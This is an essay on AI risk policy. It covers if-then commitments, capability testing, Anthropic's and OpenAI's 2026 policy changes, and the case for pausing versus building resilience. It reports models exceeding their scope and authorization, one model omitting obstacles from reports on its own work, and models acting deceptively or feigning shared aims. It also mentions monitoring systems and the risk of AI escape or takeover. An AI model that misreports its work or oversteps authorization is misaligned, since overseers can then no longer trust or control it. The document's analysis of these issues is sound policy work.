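An *if-then commitment* is a promise to adopt stated safeguards once a model has a stated capability. In an example from *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024), the capability is advising a person who has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, well enough that they have a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. Karnofsky suggests that "substantial" could mean "greater than 10 percent". A developer with such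 a model may release it only if determined users reliably fail to get that advice, and may store it only where terrorists are very unlikely to steal the weights. Otherwise the developer has to stop until it can meet both conditions. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes six capabilities that might deserve such promises.

People who disagree about when a capability will arrive can still agree to adopt safeguards once tests show that it has. Someone who expects it next year would expect the safeguards then too, while someone who thinks it will never arrive would expect to pay for little more than the tests. Transformer describes a similar proposal in which governments would plan responses to demonstrated harms as well as to capabilities.

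Testing is the difficult part, because nobody can ask beginners to build a real weapon. One of Karnofsky's suggestions is to have a human expert stand in for a future AI. Some beginners would do harmless laboratory work while exchanging messages with the expert, and others would do it without the expert's help. Researchers could run this experiment now, years before any model advises as well as the expert. It would also help show whether bad advice or a lack of practical skill held beginners back in the 2025 laboratory trial.

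Safeguards take time to build, so Karnofsky recommends that developers leave a safety margin by acting when tests suggest that the capability is near. Anthropic's first policy set the margin at a sixfold increase in scale. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, the rate in Scott Alexander's review of Cotra's forecast, a developer uses up a sixfold margin in about nine months. With tests six months apart, it could have only three months left to act. A safeguard that takes three years to build would need a margin of about 1,200-fold, and no existing test can show what a model with 1,200 times the effective compute could do. Even the sixfold margin was too hard to establish. According to Anthropic's (2026) log of policy changes, the company relied on observation and rough predictions instead in 2024.

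### When "it can't" stops being true

The simplest argument for releasing a model is that it can't do the dangerous task. To test this, testers pick an easier task that the dangerous one requires. If the model fails the easier task even after testers have tried hard to elicit the ability, it should fail the dangerous one too. For example, a model that can't recognise a contaminated cell culture in a photograph can't warn a beginner about it.

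This conclusion covers only the system the testers examined. Karnofsky notes that different prompts, further training or more tools might reveal a capability that testing missed, and a new harness has already raised Astra's score on one test from 17.5% to 98%. The argument can also stop holding if the system has lasting memory, because new notes or updated weights change the system after testing.

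An argument that a model lacks an ability should therefore hold only under stated conditions. These could include the model's version, its tools, how long it keeps memories and how hard the testers tried, and the argument could lapse when any of them changes. Clearance for a chatbot would not extend to the same model with a camera above a laboratory bench or control of the instruments. The testers' effort matters as much as the model's equipment. Anthropic admits in its log that some of its early tests left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step, though the company thought this was unlikely to have hidden much of the model's ability.

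In announcing a new policy, Anthropic (2026) explains that by February 2026 it could no longer make a strong case that the biological risk from its models was low, because they passed most of the tests it could run quickly. But passing didn't establish that the risk was high, since these tests are much easier than making a weapon. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, although stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. A developer in this position has to show that its safeguards work, which requires evidence about filters, refusals and monitoring instead of evidence about what the model can't do.

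### What happened to the promises in 2026?

In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company dropped that promise on 24 February 2026 but kept its existing safeguards. Protecting model weights at one of the higher levels defined by RAND became a recommendation for the whole industry.

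The company gave three reasons: its thresholds had proved ambiguous, the political climate had turned against regulation, and it could not meet the highest requirements alone. RAND had described the strictest level of security, meant to stop the most capable states, as "currently not possible". In place of the promise, Anthropic publishes nonbinding safety goals, publicly grades itself on them, and publishes a report on overall risk every three to six months. It also says it remains free to pause.

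Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company consider this a broken commitment. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president and had joined the company, takes significant responsibility for the change, saying he spent about a year pushing for it. His position is fairly consistent, since he had warned in his 2024 paper that voluntary promises were unlikely to hold companies back from large commercial opportunities. But a promise gives the public little protection if the company can withdraw it as the threshold approaches.

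The public goals have had some effect. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company built an automated system to find ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters, finishing it almost three months early. However, Anthropic graded this goal itself, and a company can choose goals it expects to meet.

OpenAI's thresholds led to restrictions on its models but did not stop their release. Karnofsky describes the company's first framework as barring further development of any model that still scored "critical" after safeguards. In September 2026 OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and released it with safeguards. That rule might have allowed the release, because it used the score after safeguards, but a "critical" rating no longer means that work has to stop.

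OpenAI did not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of how it behaved, not because it had reached a capability threshold. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company as saying the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. OpenAI also paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access.

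On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. In a test on recently disclosed flaws in Google's Chrome browser and the engine that runs its code, the model ran arbitrary code in 53.5% of attempts, up from 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). It solved none of the 15 hardest challenges, which involved fully protected targets. OpenAI tightened its restrictions so much that the new model is less useful than the old one even for permitted security work. People who look for flaws in order to repair them therefore get less help from it.

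The new model is also the first that OpenAI has released to the public at its "High" level for self-improvement, the ability to help build better AI. The company set up a central system, Control Room, that monitors models' tasks and can stop them. According to Infobae, GPT-6.2 Astra omits obstacles from reports on its own work more often than GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 partly for a similar fault, so outsiders can't easily tell what standard a model has to meet to be released.

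Anthropic then slowed down, although it had not crossed a stated threshold. On 30 November it paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the start of its next model's training from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research later ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the six-week delay proactive and said no particular risk had prompted it. Six weeks is about one seventeenth of the two-year gap in the example of the slow measure, but it may be enough for Anthropic to move staff to security work and set up better-protected computers, as it plans to do.

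*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that developers should stop altogether. It says that if-then commitments written in 2020 would have required a pause once AI behaved deceptively or pretended to share its developers' aims, and models have since done these things or come close. The argument shows how easily people get used to each new ability. But the paper chooses its thresholds in hindsight, and someone writing in 2020 might have chosen others, including some that turned out to be harmless. Sarma and colleagues draw a different lesson from the same history. They doubt that any single threshold will automatically trigger a response, because people argue about what it means once it is reached, and they prefer to use such indicators to guide regular reassessment.

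### Slow down, keep pace or prepare society?

Paul Christiano thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and governance to slow down more sharply later (Christiano and Wiblin). Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also wants a slower pace but considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He wants to keep authoritarian states from building advanced AI first, and he expects the technology to bring great benefits, especially in medicine. His proposed law would require risk assessments, audits, outside evaluators working inside companies, limits on AI systems improving themselves, and control of the overall pace. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers in one country, or everywhere, build AI above a stated level of capability.

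The main difficulty with slowing down is that a delay helps only if it applies to the most dangerous developers and people use the time. If careful developers slowed down but a careless rival reached the ability just as soon, the careful developers would lose influence and the world would gain no time. Amodei would restrict exports of advanced chips to China while seeking cooperation on safety. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, which would leave more room to slow down. He also points out that Amodei promises to stop if AI can't be built safely but doesn't explain how he would know.

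Building safeguards as capabilities grow avoids stopping work that may be harmless. But this approach depends on a clear signal that a threshold is near, and Anthropic's experience in biology suggests the signal may stay unclear until it is too late. It also depends on everyone taking part. Karnofsky suggests an escape clause that lets a developer stop complying if a less careful rival is close to building a more capable model. The clause would let careful developers keep competing, but it would remove the safeguards when competition is most intense.

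Laws could close that gap if someone enforced them. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes a US draft bill from June 2026 under which licensed auditors would judge whether a developer's precautions were adequate. The draft did not require companies to follow the auditors' advice, although an aide to one of its sponsors said a later version would. The draft would also have blocked states' own laws on AI development for three years. Both parties had doubts about the bill. Voluntary arrangements also give outside evaluators limited access. Zvi writes that developers have given the evaluators working inside them less access than they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

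In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor propose relying less on controlling models. They expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did. They want governments to strengthen society's resilience (its ability to withstand and recover from harm) rather than base policy on a single forecast. They would put most defences against misuse outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no way to distinguish marketing from fraud, but an email filter can block fraudulent emails whoever wrote them. They also argue that confining powerful AI to a few companies would create single points of failure.

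Resilience works best when early failures are small enough to learn from. A pandemic could kill thousands of people before a vaccine arrived, and a successful AI takeover would leave nobody able to improve the defences. Resilience makes it less important to predict when the ability will arrive, but someone still has to predict which dangers to prepare for, because stocks of masks don't help when the power fails.

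The three approaches therefore suit different harms. Societies can probably learn from the first frauds, small cyberattacks and job losses, so resilience and gradual adjustment are reasonable responses to them. With a contagious weapon or a system that could escape human control, the first failure might be too large for that approach, which strengthens the case for safeguards with wide margins and, if those aren't ready, for delay.

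### Measures that suit several forecasts

Some precautions are useful even if the feared ability never arrives. Suppose a measure costs 3 units and halves the chance of a harm that would cost 100 units. It is worth adopting only if the chance of harm without it is at least 6%. If the measure also brings 2.5 units of ordinary benefits, a 1% chance is enough. Two people who forecast 1% and 6% can then agree to adopt it.

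The entries below are judgements, based partly on how long each measure takes:

| Measure | The ability never comes | It comes in ten years | It comes next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean indoor air and early detection of outbreaks | Fewer ordinary infections | Ready | Partly ready |
| Spare transformers and manual controls for power grids | Shorter blackouts after storms | Ready | Few in place |
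| Stronger protection of model weights | Safer trade secrets | Ready if kept up to date | Some gains within months |
| Independent testers with access to unreleased models | Fewer ordinary faults | Experienced staff | Useful at once |
| Faster unemployment benefits | Help in recessions | Ready | Too late without an existing law |
| A six-month halt to training now | Delayed benefits | Little gain | Possibly very valuable |

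Karnofsky expects protecting model weights to help against dangers nobody has thought of yet, because thieves could misuse a stolen model in many ways. Sarma and colleagues favour technical expertise and independent testing whatever the timeline. They acknowledge that many preparations would not be ready if the shortest forecasts are right, and recommend starting with the quickest ones.

The value of a halt depends more on timing than that of any other measure, but governments can prepare for one without deciding to have it. They could work out which computers to monitor, who would give the order and how rival countries would check each other's compliance. A halt would be slow to arrange, but this first stage would take few resources and would shorten the delay between a warning and a response. Transformer reports that Anthropic called in June for the world to have the option of a slowdown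 or temporary pause. Amodei welcomes one early step, a hotline between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents, but it wouldn't enable either country to check whether the other had stopped training.
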